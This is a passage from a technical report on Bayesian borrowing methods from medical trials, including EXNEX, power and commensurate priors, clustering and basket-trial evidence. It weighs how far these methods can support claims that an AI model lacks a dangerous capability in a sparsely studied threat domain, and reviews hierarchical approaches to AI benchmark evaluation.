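When only the target domain has an exit, as here, EXNEX amounts to a robust mixture prior, which medical statisticians use to add data from earlier trials to a new one. The prior is

w × informative prior from the other data + (1 − w) × vague prior

*Including historical control data in simultaneous inference for pre-clinical multi-arm studies* (2026) treats the two components as competing models, one that borrows from the old data and one that ignores it. It interprets the weight on the vague component as the analyst's scepticism. *Multivariate Bayesian Dynamic Borrowing for Repeated Measures Data* notes that in practice analysts often choose the weights to keep error rates acceptable, regardless of what they believe.

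The table above shows why the weight can't measure scepticism by itself. Ratta, Saint-Hilary and colleagues (2025), in *On the interplay between prior weight and variance of the robustification component*, show that what matters is the prior odds on borrowing combined with R, the ratio of the two components' predicted standard deviations. The posterior odds are

prior odds × R × (a factor for how well each component fits)

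A very vague component is harmless if the prior weight on borrowing is lowered to match. For D, R rises from 1.8 when v is 2 to 39 when v is 50. To offset this increase, the analyst would have to lower the prior weight from 50% to about 4.5%, which would return the posterior weight to 0.21.

Ratta and colleagues therefore fix a very large variance and ask the experts which result in the new trial would leave them exactly undecided about whether the old data are relevant. They then calculate the prior weight from the answer. In the example, equal prior weights put this point at a success rate of 17% in D's study if v is 2, 40% if v is 10 and 61% if v is 50. An expert who would doubt the relevance of A, B and C after seeing a 40% success rate in D can't consistently accept the prior with a standard deviation of 50.

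The analyst can also report how high the weight must be for the conclusion to change. *Assessing efficacy in important subgroups in confirmatory trials* does this for a drug tested mostly on adults, raising the weight on the adult results from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.05 and checking what each weight implies for adolescents. With v at 2, the claim about D passes only if the prior weight on borrowing is at least 98%. A reviewer can then judge whether that much confidence in transfer from biology to cyber attack is justified.

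The centre of the vague component also matters. Weru, Kopp-Schneider and colleagues (2024) found in *Information borrowing in Bayesian clinical trials* that it can severely affect errors, although analysts often place it by default at the mean of the old data. With v at 2, the probability that α_D exceeds the threshold falls from 50% to 30% if the centre moves from −1 to −3, the average of A, B and C. The component meant to protect D from the other domains then pulls D towards them. A larger variance makes the centre irrelevant, but it only helps if the weight falls too.

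Weru and colleagues also warn that the posterior can have two peaks, a sign of unresolved conflict between the old data and the new. In D, with v at 2, the peaks are at success rates of about 6% and 35%. The average on the log-odds scale corresponds to 25%, which matches neither peak, so a developer who reported only the average would hide the conflict.

### Heavy-tailed domain distributions

The bell curve in the top layer makes a domain many times τ from the average practically impossible. An analyst can replace it with a Student's t distribution:

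α_d = μ + τ × t_ν

The degrees of freedom, ν (nu), control how heavy the tails are. A large ν reproduces the bell curve, while a small ν allows an occasional domain to lie far from the others. Weru and colleagues use three degrees of freedom in the vague component of their mixture so that the analysis discards old data completely when the conflict is extreme.

Suppose the average of the domains is fixed at −3.00 and τ is 0.3. A normal distribution gives D an estimate of −2.85 and an upper bound of −2.37. With a t distribution with three degrees of freedom, the estimate rises only slightly, to −2.66, but the bound rises to −1.56, or 17%. The claim still passes, with a 2% probability that α_D exceeds the threshold.

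Heavy tails do little here because D's study is so imprecise that chance explains its result almost as well as a real difference does. If the same result had a standard error of 0.4, like those in A, B and C, the bell curve would estimate D at −2.10, or 11%, and the t distribution at −0.78, or 31%. Heavy tails thus limit borrowing most when an outlying domain already has good evidence of its own.

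The analyst also has to choose ν. *The impact of using different random-effects models in meta-analysis* instead estimates ν from the data, with a prior that keeps it above 2. But only rare, extreme values show how heavy a distribution's tails are, and four domains may include none.

### Power priors

A power prior discounts the other domains' data before the analysis of D begins. It raises their likelihood, the function that measures how well each possible value of α_D fits those data, to a power ω between 0 and 1:

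prior for α_D ∝ (likelihood of the data from A, B and C)^ω × initial prior

Raising a normal likelihood to the power ω multiplies its precision by ω, so 100 participants count as 10 when ω = 0.1. The analysis merges all the domains at ω = 1 and ignores A, B and C at ω = 0.

The merged estimate for A, B and C is −3.00, with a standard error of 0.23. D's upper bound is −1.30 (21%) at ω = 0.1, so the claim passes, but −0.65 (34%) at ω = 0.05, so it fails. The verdict changes at about ω = 0.07, which counts the roughly 400 participants in the other three domains as about 30 participants in D. Expressing ω as a number of participants makes it easy to explain, but if the analyst fixes ω in advance, no result from D can change it.

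Adaptive versions set ω from the data. *Systematic comparison of Bayesian basket trial designs with unequal sample sizes* (Schmitt and Baumann, 2024) describes one that caps ω so that no single basket counts for more than the target basket, then multiplies the cap by 1 − γ, where γ runs from 0 for identical results to 1 for completely different ones.

D's study has a ninth of the precision of each other domain, so the cap on ω is 1/9 if precision is used in place of sample size. With the cap alone, the upper bound is −1.39 (20%) and the claim passes, because the other three domains, each reduced to D's weight, together still have three times the weight of D. The discount for dissimilarity lowers ω to about 0.04, which raises the upper bound to −0.40 (40%), and the claim fails.

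This adjustment relies on the one small study it is supposed to correct for. If the true value of α_D were −0.5, a study of that size would give −2 or lower about one time in ten. The results would then look similar, ω would double, and the upper bound would be −1.56, or 17%. A result in D that was low by chance would lower the estimate directly and increase the borrowing that lowers it further.

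### Commensurate priors

A commensurate prior models the difference between the target and the other domains explicitly:

α_D ~ Normal(α₀, κ²)

Here α₀ is the common value for A, B and C, and κ (kappa) is the standard deviation of D's difference from α₀. This resembles the top layer of the hierarchical model, where close agreement among A, B and C is evidence of a small τ and so pulls D closer to them. But κ describes only D's departure from the others, so their agreement doesn't help estimate κ. A commensurate prior is therefore a better fit when the well-studied domains resemble one another for reasons that may not apply to D, such as a shared need for laboratory work.

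But the only information about κ is the observed difference between D and the others, 2.5 with a standard error of 1.22. This difference is most probable when κ is 2.2, and a likelihood-ratio test at the 5% level would not reject any value from 0 to about 28. The claim passes only if κ is below 0.83, so whether it passes depends on the prior, as it did with τ. Ratta and colleagues note that power, commensurate and mixture priors all need a tuning parameter for the amount of borrowing.

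### Clustering of domains

The models so far compare D with the other domains as a block. Clustering can group some domains and leave others separate. Schmitt and Baumann describe a version that lists every way of dividing the baskets into groups with equal success rates, analyses each division separately, and averages the results, weighted by posterior probability. There are five ways to divide three baskets and 15 ways to divide four.

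The four domains in the example can be divided into groups in 15 ways, and D is alone in five of them. If all divisions are equally probable beforehand and each group's level has a prior centred at −1 with a standard deviation of 2, the data raise the probability that D is alone from 33% to 73%. The probability that all four domains share one level is 12%. The probability that α_D exceeds the threshold is about 47%, so the claim fails.

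The Jeffreys–Lindley effect also applies here. Each additional group needs its own prior, and a vague prior lowers the posterior probability of having more groups. If the prior standard deviation of the group levels is 50, the probability that D is in its own group falls to about 16%.

For larger collections, analysts often use a Dirichlet process, a prior that lets the number of groups grow with the data. Its concentration parameter, α, sets how readily a new group forms. If A, B and C are already together, the prior probability that D starts its own group is α/(α + 3). With α = 1 and group levels as before, D's study raises this probability from 25% to 57%. With α = 0.1, it rises from 3% to only 12%. The review *Bayesian cluster analysis* says the corresponding parameter in models with a fixed number of clusters is also influential. *NP-LEAP* (2026) uses Dirichlet processes for old trial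 data, with separate clusters for data that are exchangeable with the new trial and data that aren't. It also puts a prior on α, but with four domains the result would again depend mostly on that prior.

Borrowing can also depend on pairwise similarity, without distinct groups. Jin, Riviere and colleagues (2020), in *Bayesian Methods for the Analysis of Early-Phase Oncology Basket Trials*, give each pair of baskets a correlation that declines with the distance between their separate posteriors. One of their distance measures, the Hellinger distance, runs from 0 to 1. It is about 0.84 between domains D and B, and would still be 0.47 if their estimates were identical, because D's posterior is three times as wide as B's. A domain can therefore look different only because it is poorly studied. The adaptive power prior avoids this by reducing the more precise likelihood to the precision of the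 other before comparing them.

### Learning how much to borrow

A fixed power prior sets the degree of borrowing in advance. EXNEX, robust mixtures, commensurate priors, adaptive power priors and clustering adjust it to the data, and heavy tails do so indirectly. The adjustment can be only as reliable as the evidence on whether domain D resembles the others, and that evidence comes from the anchor studies in D.

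One small study gives only weak evidence for or against borrowing. In the EXNEX model with v at 2, the weight on borrowing starts at 0.50. It would rise to 0.73 if D's study had agreed exactly with A, B and C, with an estimate of −3.0. The actual result, which is far from the other domains, lowers it to 0.21. If D's study had been as precise as the evidence in A, B and C, agreement would have raised the weight to 0.85, and the actual result would have lowered it to 0.0003. At that precision, the actual result would leave a weight of less than 1% on borrowing even if the non-exchangeable part had a standard deviation of 50.

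In a domain with no anchors, the weight on borrowing stays where the analyst set it. Methods that learn this weight from data then work like methods that fix it in advance, but are harder to explain to a reviewer.

Putting a prior on the weight doesn't help. Daniells and colleagues cite a 2023 proof that only the mean of such a prior affects the result. For D, this is because the probability of D's data is a linear function of the weight, so averaging it over the prior gives its value at the prior's mean. A prior spread evenly between 0 and 1 therefore gives the same result as fixing the weight at 0.5.

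The weight can be estimated when many comparisons share it. *Informing the Borrowing Process for Dose-Finding Trials* studies several drugs, each tested in a source population and a target population, and uses all of them to estimate how often the source population's dose-toxicity curve also holds in the target population. For AI, pairs of domains with good anchors in both could be used to estimate how often one domain's relation holds in another. As with the prior for τ, some of these pairs could come from harmless domains.

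### Separate borrowing for intercepts and slopes

In its basic form, EXNEX treats either all of a domain's parameters as exchangeable with those of other domains or none of them. METR's comparison of domains suggested that slopes are more alike than heights, so a domain might reasonably borrow information about its slope but not its height.

*Robust Bayesian hierarchical models for basket trials* (Cao, Mozgunov and Zheng, 2025) extends EXNEX to two quantities per basket, a drug's effect on the disease and its toxicity. The model has four components, which treat both quantities as exchangeable, only the effect, only the toxicity, or neither. *A Bayesian Phase I/II basket design with robust information borrowing* (Cao, Zheng and Mozgunov, 2026) adapts this model to curves, which makes it similar to a model of proxy–outcome relations. Each subtrial has a curve relating dose to toxicity, defined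 by its level at a reference dose and its slope. The first component borrows information on both, the second borrows only on the slope and gives the level a separate prior, and the third borrows on neither. The drug-curve paper with several compounds instead gives the intercept and slope a borrowing weight each.

For threat domains, the reference dose becomes x₀, the proxy score of the AI model under review, and the three components are

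| Component | Height α_D | Slope β_D |
|---|---|---|
| Full borrowing | Normal(μ, τ²) | Normal(μ_β, τ_β²) |
| Slope only | Normal(m, v²) | Normal(μ_β, τ_β²) |
| No borrowing | Normal(m, v²) | Normal(m_β, v_β²) |

The second component assumes that a better test score raises the odds of success by a similar factor in every domain, but lets each domain have any starting level.

The benefit of the slope-only component depends on which AI model D's study used. In the earlier case of a study one unit below x₀, borrowing a slope with a standard deviation of 0.5 gave an adjusted result with a standard error of 1.3. An analyst who did not borrow and allowed the slope a standard deviation of 2 would get a standard error of 2.3. Borrowing the slope therefore gives a much smaller standard error without assuming that D's level resembles the others, but the reduction is far from enough for the claim to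 pass.

In the running example, however, D's study was at x₀, so the second and third components make the same prediction for D. The 2026 design's simulations give each component a prior weight of one third. With those weights, the prior probability of borrowing D's height is 1/3 instead of 1/2, and the posterior weight falls from 0.21 to 0.12. Adding a component to handle slopes therefore also changes how much the model borrows for heights, unless the analyst adjusts the prior weights to compensate.

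Distinguishing more components also takes more evidence. A single anchor can't show whether D's slope is exchangeable. Two anchors at different scores give an estimate of the slope, but its standard error is the combined standard error of the two studies divided by the distance between the scores. For two studies like D's with scores one unit apart, that would be 1.7, more than three times the assumed spread between domains.

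### The devices side by side

The table covers the case where the target domain is more dangerous than the others, since that is when borrowing can make a false claim pass.

| Device | What the analyst must choose | With one or two small anchors in the target domain | If the target domain is the outlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| EXNEX | Prior weight on borrowing; τ; centre and spread of the non-exchangeable part | The weight moves moderately, and a vague alternative can reverse the movement | Stops borrowing once the domain's own evidence is precise; before that, the posterior may have two peaks |
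| Robust mixture prior | Prior weight, centre and spread of the vague component, chosen together | As for EXNEX | As for EXNEX; a vague component centred on the other domains adds a further pull |
| Heavy-tailed distribution | Degrees of freedom; τ | Close to ordinary pooling, with a somewhat higher upper bound | Keeps its own estimate if its study is precise; otherwise moves towards the average |
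| Fixed power prior | The power ω | ω determines the result and doesn't respond to conflict | Pulled towards the others by the chosen amount |
| Adaptive power prior | A cap and a measure of similarity | The power follows a noisy comparison | Borrows less if the difference shows; a chance agreement increases the error |
| Commensurate prior | The prior on κ | The prior on κ largely decides | Borrows less as evidence of the difference accumulates |
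| Clustering | A prior on groupings and on group levels | Group membership remains uncertain and depends on the priors | Can form its own group, but a vague prior on levels discourages this |
| Separate borrowing for height and slope | Weights for each combination; priors for unborrowed heights and slopes | One anchor can't test the slope; two test it poorly | Can keep its own height while borrowing a slope, which misleads if the slope differs too |

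## Gains and errors measured in medicine

To measure how much pooling improves precision and how often it leads to a false claim, researchers need either many anchor studies or simulated data for which they know the truth, and medical statisticians have both.

A cancer drug's effect on survival takes years to measure, so trials often report a surrogate endpoint, an earlier result that is expected to predict the final one. Examples are tumour response (whether the tumour shrinks) and progression-free survival (the time until the cancer grows or the patient dies). The surrogate corresponds to a proxy, a class of drugs that work in a similar way corresponds to a domain, and each trial that measured both the surrogate and survival corresponds to an anchor.

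Relations between outcomes in medicine can also fail to transfer. Papanikos and colleagues describe an example from advanced colorectal cancer. In 2007, Buyse and colleagues found a strong link between progression-free survival and overall survival, using only trials of modern chemotherapy. When Ciani and colleagues included newer targeted drugs in 2015, the link looked much less satisfactory, and they concluded that a relation found in one drug class may not apply to others.

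### The Daniels and Hughes model

In 1997, Daniels and Hughes published a model for testing surrogates across trials. For each trial, it assumes

true effect on the final outcome = λ₀ + λ₁ × (true effect on the surrogate) + residual

In the Daniels and Hughes model, the residual has standard deviation ψ, as in the middle layer of the model for AI anchors, but both quantities are differences between a treated group and a control group. The Daniels and Hughes model also allows for measurement error in the surrogate, whereas the model for AI anchors treats the proxy score as exact.

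A good surrogate has to meet three criteria, which Papanikos and colleagues apply as follows:

- The 95% credible interval for the slope, λ₁, excludes zero, so the surrogate carries information about the outcome.
- The interval for the intercept, λ₀, includes zero, so a drug with no effect on the surrogate should have no effect on the outcome.
- The data favour ψ = 0 over other values by a factor of more than 3.3, so the surrogate predicts the outcome almost perfectly.

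Scarce data widen the intervals, which makes the slope criterion harder to meet and the intercept criterion easier. A surrogate can therefore fail because it is poor or because there are too few trials.

### Gains and losses in nine simulated scenarios

Papanikos and colleagues simulated trials in five treatment classes and compared three analyses. One treated each class separately, one pooled slopes and intercepts across classes, and one used a mixture like EXNEX that allowed each slope to fall outside the common distribution. They combined three patterns of true relations with three amounts of data and simulated each of the nine scenarios 1,000 times.

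The table shows the scenarios with the most and least data. Widths are relative to those from separate analysis, and the error is the average distance between the estimated and true slope.

| True relations | Trials per class | Width of slope interval, pooled | Width of prediction interval, pooled | Slope error: separate / pooled / mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar slopes | 16 | 0.72 | 0.93 | 0.08 / 0.06 / 0.06 |
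| Similar slopes | 4 to 10 | 0.52 | 0.67 | 0.13 / 0.07 / 0.07 |
| One outlying slope | 16 | 0.90 | 0.97 | 0.09 / 0.08 / 0.07 |
| One outlying slope | 4 to 10 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.15 / 0.17 / 0.14 |
| Some strong and some weak surrogates | 16 | 0.79 | 0.96 | 0.11 / 0.09 / 0.09 |
| Some strong and some weak surrogates | 4 to 10 | 0.56 | 0.72 | 0.19 / 0.12 / 0.12 |

Pooling helped most when the classes were similar and had few trials. It nearly halved both the width of the slope interval and the error, and the intervals still contained the true slope 99% of the time. All five classes had good surrogates in this scenario, and pooling identified them 89% of the time, compared with 56% for separate analysis. With 16 trials per class, pooling made predictions only 7% more precise.

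In all nine scenarios, the average gain was smaller than the one assumed for domain D, whose standard deviation fell to about a third of its original size at τ = 0.3. However, the averages include classes with far more data than D has.

In the outlier scenarios, four classes had slopes between 1.55 and 1.70 and the fifth had a slope of 0.60. When the outlying class had only four trials, pooling made the intervals 30% narrower even though it increased the average error from 0.15 to 0.17. An analyst who looked only at the intervals would have wrongly concluded that the estimates had improved.

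These figures are averages over all five classes, so the outlier probably did worse. The pooled intervals contained the true slope 96% of the time on average, but that average is also what would result if the intervals for the four similar classes always contained the true slope and the outlier's interval did so only 80% of the time.

The mixture did best in this scenario, with an error of 0.14, but it didn't isolate the outlier, and with four trials it still gave the outlying class a weight of 0.80 on borrowing. The weight was 0.31 with eight trials and 0.56 with 16, so more data did not steadily reduce borrowing. One likely reason for the high weight with four trials is the vague prior on the non-exchangeable slopes, which favours borrowing when the data are weak.

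The results seem to favour pooling more in the scenarios with strong and weak surrogates. With few trials, separate analysis identified the good surrogate in the smallest class 6% of the time, while pooling identified it 82% of the time. Pooling rarely misclassified a weak surrogate as strong, with rates of 7% and 3% in the two weak classes, compared with 6% and 3% for separate analysis. However, the weak classes differed from the strong ones mainly in their residual scatter, ψ, which the model estimated separately for each class, so pooling the slopes and intercepts could do little to hide that difference. The scenarios do not show what happens when a surrogate is weak because its slope is close to zero.

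### Colorectal cancer

Papanikos and colleagues then applied the three analyses to real trials of chemotherapy, anti-EGFR drugs and anti-angiogenic drugs. Anti-EGFR drugs block a receptor that triggers cell growth, and anti-angiogenic drugs block the growth of blood vessels that supply a tumour. The table shows how well tumour response predicted progression-free survival. The slopes are negative because drugs that shrink more tumours tend to reduce the risk of progression or death.

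| Class | Trials | Slope, analysed alone (95% interval) | Slope, pooled (95% interval) | Median prediction error: alone / pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemotherapy | 17 | −0.261 (−0.402 to −0.097) | −0.267 (−0.406 to −0.111) | 0.108 / 0.104 |
| Anti-EGFR | 8 | −0.140 (−0.366 to 0.019) | −0.187 (−0.421 to −0.027) | 0.132 / 0.112 |
| Anti-angiogenic | 10 | −0.786 (−1.197 to −0.455) | −0.674 (−1.060 to −0.271) | 0.145 / 0.206 |

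To obtain the prediction errors, the researchers left out each trial's result for progression-free survival in turn, predicted it from that trial's tumour response and the other trials, and compared the prediction with the actual result.

When anti-EGFR drugs were analysed alone, tumour response failed as a surrogate because the slope interval included zero. After pooling, tumour response met all three criteria. For anti-angiogenic drugs, whose slope was much steeper than the others, pooling increased the median prediction error by 42%. Across all three classes, the median error rose from 0.123 to 0.128.

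The mixture didn't prevent the damage, since its error for anti-angiogenic drugs was also 0.206. Its weight on borrowing rose from 0.5 before the data to 0.93 for this class and about 0.95 for the other two. Papanikos and colleagues suspect that the intercepts contributed to the error, because predictions depend on both slopes and intercepts, and the mixture let slopes leave the common distribution but still pooled all the intercepts.

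### Is the changed verdict a gain or an artefact?

The new conclusion about anti-EGFR drugs is arguably a gain. The original interval only just included zero and overlapped substantially with the interval for chemotherapy. Eight trials may have been too few to establish a real relation. Pooling also reduced the median prediction error for these drugs by 15%, which suggests the other classes contributed useful information.

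But pooling didn't make the slope estimate more precise; the interval was 0.385 wide before pooling and 0.394 after. The verdict changed because the interval moved by about 0.05 towards the steeper slopes of the other classes, less than a fifth of the distance to the average of the three separate slopes. Those other classes include the anti-angiogenic drugs, the one class for which pooling made predictions worse. If the anti-EGFR relation really is weak, a shift like this would make it look stronger than it is.

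The same drugs give the opposite result when progression-free survival is the surrogate and overall survival the outcome. With nine anti-EGFR trials, pooling narrowed the slope interval from (−0.544, 1.031) to (−0.157, 0.640), half its original width, and cut the median prediction error from 0.140 to 0.102. The gain in precision is much clearer here, but the interval still included zero, so progression-free survival failed as a surrogate both before and after pooling.

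A pass or fail on the criteria is therefore a poor measure of what pooling achieved. For anti-EGFR drugs, pooling changed tumour response from an "invalid" to a "valid" surrogate for progression-free survival, but it narrowed the prediction interval for a new drug's effect on that outcome by only about 3%. It is also unclear whether the new verdict is right.

Papanikos and colleagues come close to this view. They used the criteria mainly to compare models, and suggest that precise criteria may be unnecessary if analysts look at how wide the predictions are. The equivalent in AI safety is to compare the predicted outcome with the threshold of harm, without first declaring a benchmark valid for a domain.

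### False positives in basket trials

Basket trials provide evidence on the more dangerous kind of error. They measure the outcome directly in every cancer, so they use no proxy and pool only the heights. A false positive, which is a claim that the drug works in a cancer where it doesn't, corresponds to a false inability claim about D, because in both cases good results elsewhere make an exception look like the rest.

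In 2013, Berry and colleagues reported that hierarchical models accurately sorted cancers into those that respond to a drug and those that don't. But the same year, Freidlin and Korn (cited by Jin and colleagues) showed that pooling can pull the estimates too far towards the common average and produce many false positives in the cancers that don't respond.

Statisticians responded with methods that borrow more selectively, such as EXNEX. Liu and colleagues proposed testing for heterogeneity partway through the trial and pooling only if the test finds no significant difference. Jin and colleagues compared both methods with their own, which borrows by similarity.

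The simulations tested a drug in six cancers, with up to 24 patients each. The response rate was 40% in cancers where the drug worked and 20% in the others. Each method used a cut-off chosen to give false positives about 10% of the time if the drug worked in none of the cancers. Each cell of the table gives the false-positive rate, followed by the share of responding cancers that the method detected.

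| Method | One of six responds | Three of six respond | Five of six respond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate analysis | 10.1% / 82.4% | 9.9% / 81.3% | 10.3% / 81.8% |
| Hierarchical model | 18.5% / 71.3% | 35.7% / 90.0% | 63.1% / 96.8% |
| Heterogeneity test before pooling | 13.4% / 80.7% | 20.1% / 86.3% | 32.0% / 89.6% |
| EXNEX | 14.2% / 78.9% | 23.0% / 88.0% | 33.6% / 93.6% |
| Borrowing by similarity | 14.5% / 79.1% | 19.4% / 88.7% | 25.6% / 91.1% |

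The last column resembles the situation in which A, B and C are safe and D is not. The ordinary hierarchical model detected nearly all the responding cancers, but it also indicated a response in the sixth cancer 63% of the time. EXNEX roughly halved that rate, but it was still more than three times the intended 10%. The heterogeneity test did about as well as EXNEX.

Pooling also weakened the trial's safeguard of stopping recruitment partway through for any cancer in which success looked unlikely. The researchers stopped early for the non-responding cancer in about 20% of simulations when they analyzed each cancer separately, but in only 1% with the hierarchical model, because results in the other five cancers made the drug look promising there too.

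In the same scenario, pooling with EXNEX still reached the right conclusion for all six cancers more often (45.5% of simulations) than separate analysis (32.3%) or the ordinary hierarchical model (25.7%). EXNEX is therefore better for a company that wants to sort all six cancers correctly, but separate analysis is safer for patients with the sixth cancer. Stein likewise distinguished total error from the error in one particular mean.

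Jin and colleagues found that, even with 12 cancers, the hierarchical model and EXNEX controlled false positives poorly. The two methods had an advantage in detecting responses only when the drug worked in most of the cancers.

### Small baskets next to large ones

The baskets in that simulation were all the same size, but D has much less data than A, B and C. Schmitt and Baumann compared seven methods in trials with 100 patients in five baskets of different sizes. They tuned each method to make as many correct decisions as possible while keeping the chance of any false positive at about 5% if the drug worked in none of the baskets.

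In one scenario, the drug worked in three baskets of 25 to 30 patients each but not in two baskets of 10. The hierarchical model produced false positives in each small basket about 18% of the time. When the drug worked in none of the five baskets, the rate was 0.7%. Checking the model only in that second case would therefore have missed nearly all of the problem.

The false positive rate in the small baskets depended heavily on how much was borrowed from the large ones. It was 32% with a power prior that had no cap on borrowing, and about 17% with a version that limited each large basket to the weight of the small one. The worst method, which had no such cap and also shared prior information between baskets, reached about 40%.

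EXNEX was hardly better than the ordinary hierarchical model, with a rate of about 18%. Schmitt and Baumann explain that their tuning resulted in a prior weight of 0.8 or 0.9 on borrowing, which made the two methods very similar. They also gave the non-exchangeable part a standard deviation of 100 on the log-odds scale, and an alternative this vague also favours borrowing.

Their study didn't confirm the good results that Berry and colleagues reported in 2013, although they note that Berry's comparison involved different methods. The overall differences were small: in the trials whose baskets grew in equal steps from 10 to 30 patients, the hierarchical model classified an average of 4.16 of the five baskets correctly, compared with 4.24 for the best method. The average number of correct decisions is therefore a poor guide to how often a method fails in a small, exceptional basket.

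### Why calibration cannot remove the trade-off

Basket trials normally set the cut-off by assuming that the drug works in none of the cancers. Daniells and colleagues argue against relying on this assumption, because researchers usually expect a drug to work in at least one cancer. They cite three simulation studies in which the highest false-positive rate exceeded its target by 72.5%, 135% and 236%.

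They propose choosing the cut-off by simulating many scenarios, including those where the drug works in only some cancers, and keeping the average false-positive rate at 10%. Analysts can give more weight to scenarios they consider more likely. In their simulations, this greatly reduced false positives, with a small loss of power in a few cases. But an average of 10% still allows a much higher rate in the scenario where one cancer is the exception.

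The four-domain example shows what it would take to control that scenario directly. Suppose D's true height is exactly −1, so the claim that it lies below the threshold is false. Suppose also that researchers repeat D's small study many times while the results in A, B and C stay the same. The table shows how often the false claim would pass.

| Analysis of D | False claim passes |
|---|---|
| D alone | 5% |
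| Hierarchical model, τ = 1.5 | 11% |
| Hierarchical model, τ = 0.75 | 59% |
| Hierarchical model, τ = 0.3 | almost always |
| EXNEX, τ = 0.3, non-exchangeable standard deviation of 2 | 11% |
| EXNEX, τ = 0.3, non-exchangeable standard deviation of 50 | 54% |

The developer could require more certainty before accepting the claim. At τ = 0.75, raising the required probability from 95% to 99.7% would bring the error rate back down to 5%. However, the claim would then pass only if D's study gave log-odds below about −2.97, the same cut-off as without pooling. The cut-offs match because, with the other domains' results fixed, each of these analyses amounts to a cut-off for D's own study, and only one cut-off gives an error rate of 5%.

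An analyst who pools therefore has to accept more false claims when D is a dangerous exception in order to pass more true claims when D resembles the other domains. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how likely and how harmful such an exception would be.

### One mutation, two cancers

The patients in a basket trial all have tumours with a mutation that the drug targets, which is a biological reason to expect similar results across cancer types. Results can still differ, as they did for vemurafenib, which blocks the protein that the BRAF V600 mutation makes overactive. The drug shrinks many melanomas with this mutation, but used alone it does little against colorectal cancers that have it. Colorectal cancer cells tend to compensate by reactivating growth signals through the receptor EGFR, which melanoma cells usually have little of.

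Daniells and colleagues describe the design of VE-BASKET, a 122-patient trial of vemurafenib in cancers with BRAF V600 mutations, including colorectal cancer. The researchers considered the drug inactive at a response rate of 15% and aimed for 45%, with about 13 patients per basket. Three of the original baskets closed because too few patients enrolled.

Suppose that, in a trial of this size, one of 13 colorectal patients responds (8%) and the average response rate in the other baskets is known to be 45%. The colorectal result has a standard error of 1.04 on the log-odds scale, slightly smaller than D's. At τ = 0.3, the pooled estimate would be 41%, so a drug that failed in 12 of 13 patients would appear close to its target. At τ = 1.5, the estimate would be 15%.

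The shared mutation was a real similarity, but a difference elsewhere in the cell determined whether the drug worked. The argument that threat domains should be pooled because AI models have a general ability has the same weakness.

### Differences between drug trials and AI anchors

The evidence from medicine comes from much better data than AI evaluators have. The colorectal analysis used 8 to 17 trials per class for each surrogate, and the smallest class in the simulations had four trials, whereas D has a single study. Even with three classes and 35 trials, the data were sometimes too sparse for the method. In 0.5% of its computation steps, the mixture treated only one class as exchangeable, so that class had no other to borrow from.

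The drug trials were all randomised, unlike some AI anchors such as Mosk's study. A randomised drug trial measures the difference between two groups formed by chance, so many peculiarities of its patients and hospitals cancel out. Even in a randomised uplift trial, however, an inability claim may concern the success rate of people who have the model rather than the difference between groups, and that rate still depends on the participants' skill and the difficulty of the task.

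Even a randomised trial can underestimate a treatment's effect if control participants also receive the treatment. Papanikos and colleagues note that some colorectal cancer trials let control patients switch to the new drug once their cancer progressed, which made its effect on survival look smaller. Control participants who secretly use a chatbot distort an uplift trial in the same way, except that the trial then understates a danger rather than a benefit.

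Medical and AI proxies also differ in how they relate to the outcome of interest. Progression-free survival counts deaths as well as tumour growth, so it overlaps with overall survival by definition, whereas a multiple-choice benchmark has no such overlap with success in a laboratory. A drug also stays the same after its trial, while developers replace AI models within months.

Basket trials usually take place early in a drug's development. Researchers can accept a false-positive rate of 10% because a promising drug normally goes through larger trials before many patients receive it. If a developer releases a model's weights based on a false inability claim, there is no later trial where it could discover the mistake and withdraw the model.

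## Partial pooling in AI evaluation so far

AI researchers already use partial pooling, but mostly for easier problems than the claim about D. The table lists three uses that share the same mathematics but address different questions.

| What the analyst pools | Groups | Evidence in each group | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test items | Topics or tasks in a benchmark | An AI model's answers | What is the AI model's true proxy score? |
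| Tasks in an anchor study | Tasks | Participants' successes and failures | How much did AI help people in this study? |
| Proxy–outcome relations | Threat domains | Anchor studies | What outcome does a proxy score imply in the target domain? |

### Pooling test items

Repeated runs of one task are not independent evidence about an AI model's general ability. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) gives an example with 20 tasks, 20 runs of each, and an average success rate of 48%. The standard error is 2.5 percentage points if all 400 runs are treated as independent, but 7.3 points if differences between tasks are taken into account. The 400 runs therefore provide only about as much information as 46 independent runs.

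The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, has published software for such data. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) describes the method and applies it to three cases. In the first, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 1,257 coding questions and 6,768 reasoning questions. The hierarchical model estimates its accuracy at 47% for coding (95% interval 44% to 49%) and 84% for reasoning (83% to 85%).

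A simple average over all the answers would be about 78%, because most of the questions are about reasoning. HiBayES instead puts overall performance midway between the two domain scores. This is arguably a better definition of overall performance, but an analyst could get a similar number by averaging the two scores. The hierarchical model's main advantage is that it also gives an interval for the overall figure.

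The second case compares Claude 3.5 Sonnet with GPT-4o on four benchmarks, two for each domain. The hierarchical model and ordinary t-tests found differences on the same two benchmarks. Pooling added little because each benchmark had many questions, between 257 and 3,498.

The third case has less data per task. Four AI models attempted 165 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark that requires using tools over several steps, with about ten attempts per task in each setting. On most tasks, the attempts either all succeeded or all failed. An ordinary binomial model fits this pattern badly, so Luettgau and colleagues used a beta-binomial model, which lets success rates vary more from task to task. The beta-binomial model predicted the data better. More reasoning effort helped o3-mini at every level of difficulty and o1 on all but the hardest tasks.

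Luettgau and colleagues recommend hierarchical models for evaluations with fewer than 20 data points, but pooling works best when there are many groups with few observations in each. GAIA has 165 tasks from which to estimate how much tasks differ, while an analyst with four threat domains has only four groups.

They treat two AI models as equivalent if the narrower interval lies entirely inside the wider one. This rule would be dangerous in a safety case, because an interval can be wide just because the study was small. The interval for the five novices with ChatGPT at Los Alamos ran from 22% to 88%, so under this rule their success rate would be equivalent to any precisely measured rate from about 25% to 85%.

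### The comparison with the cluster bootstrap

The bootstrap is a common alternative to hierarchical models. It draws many new samples from the data with replacement, recalculates the result for each, and uses the variation between results to measure uncertainty. A cluster bootstrap draws whole groups, such as a task with all its runs. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) explains that a hierarchical bootstrap also redraws the observations within each group, which makes it more conservative. *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026) proposes a hierarchical bootstrap for AI agents that operate computers. Within each app, this method redraws scenarios, then configurations, then individual runs.

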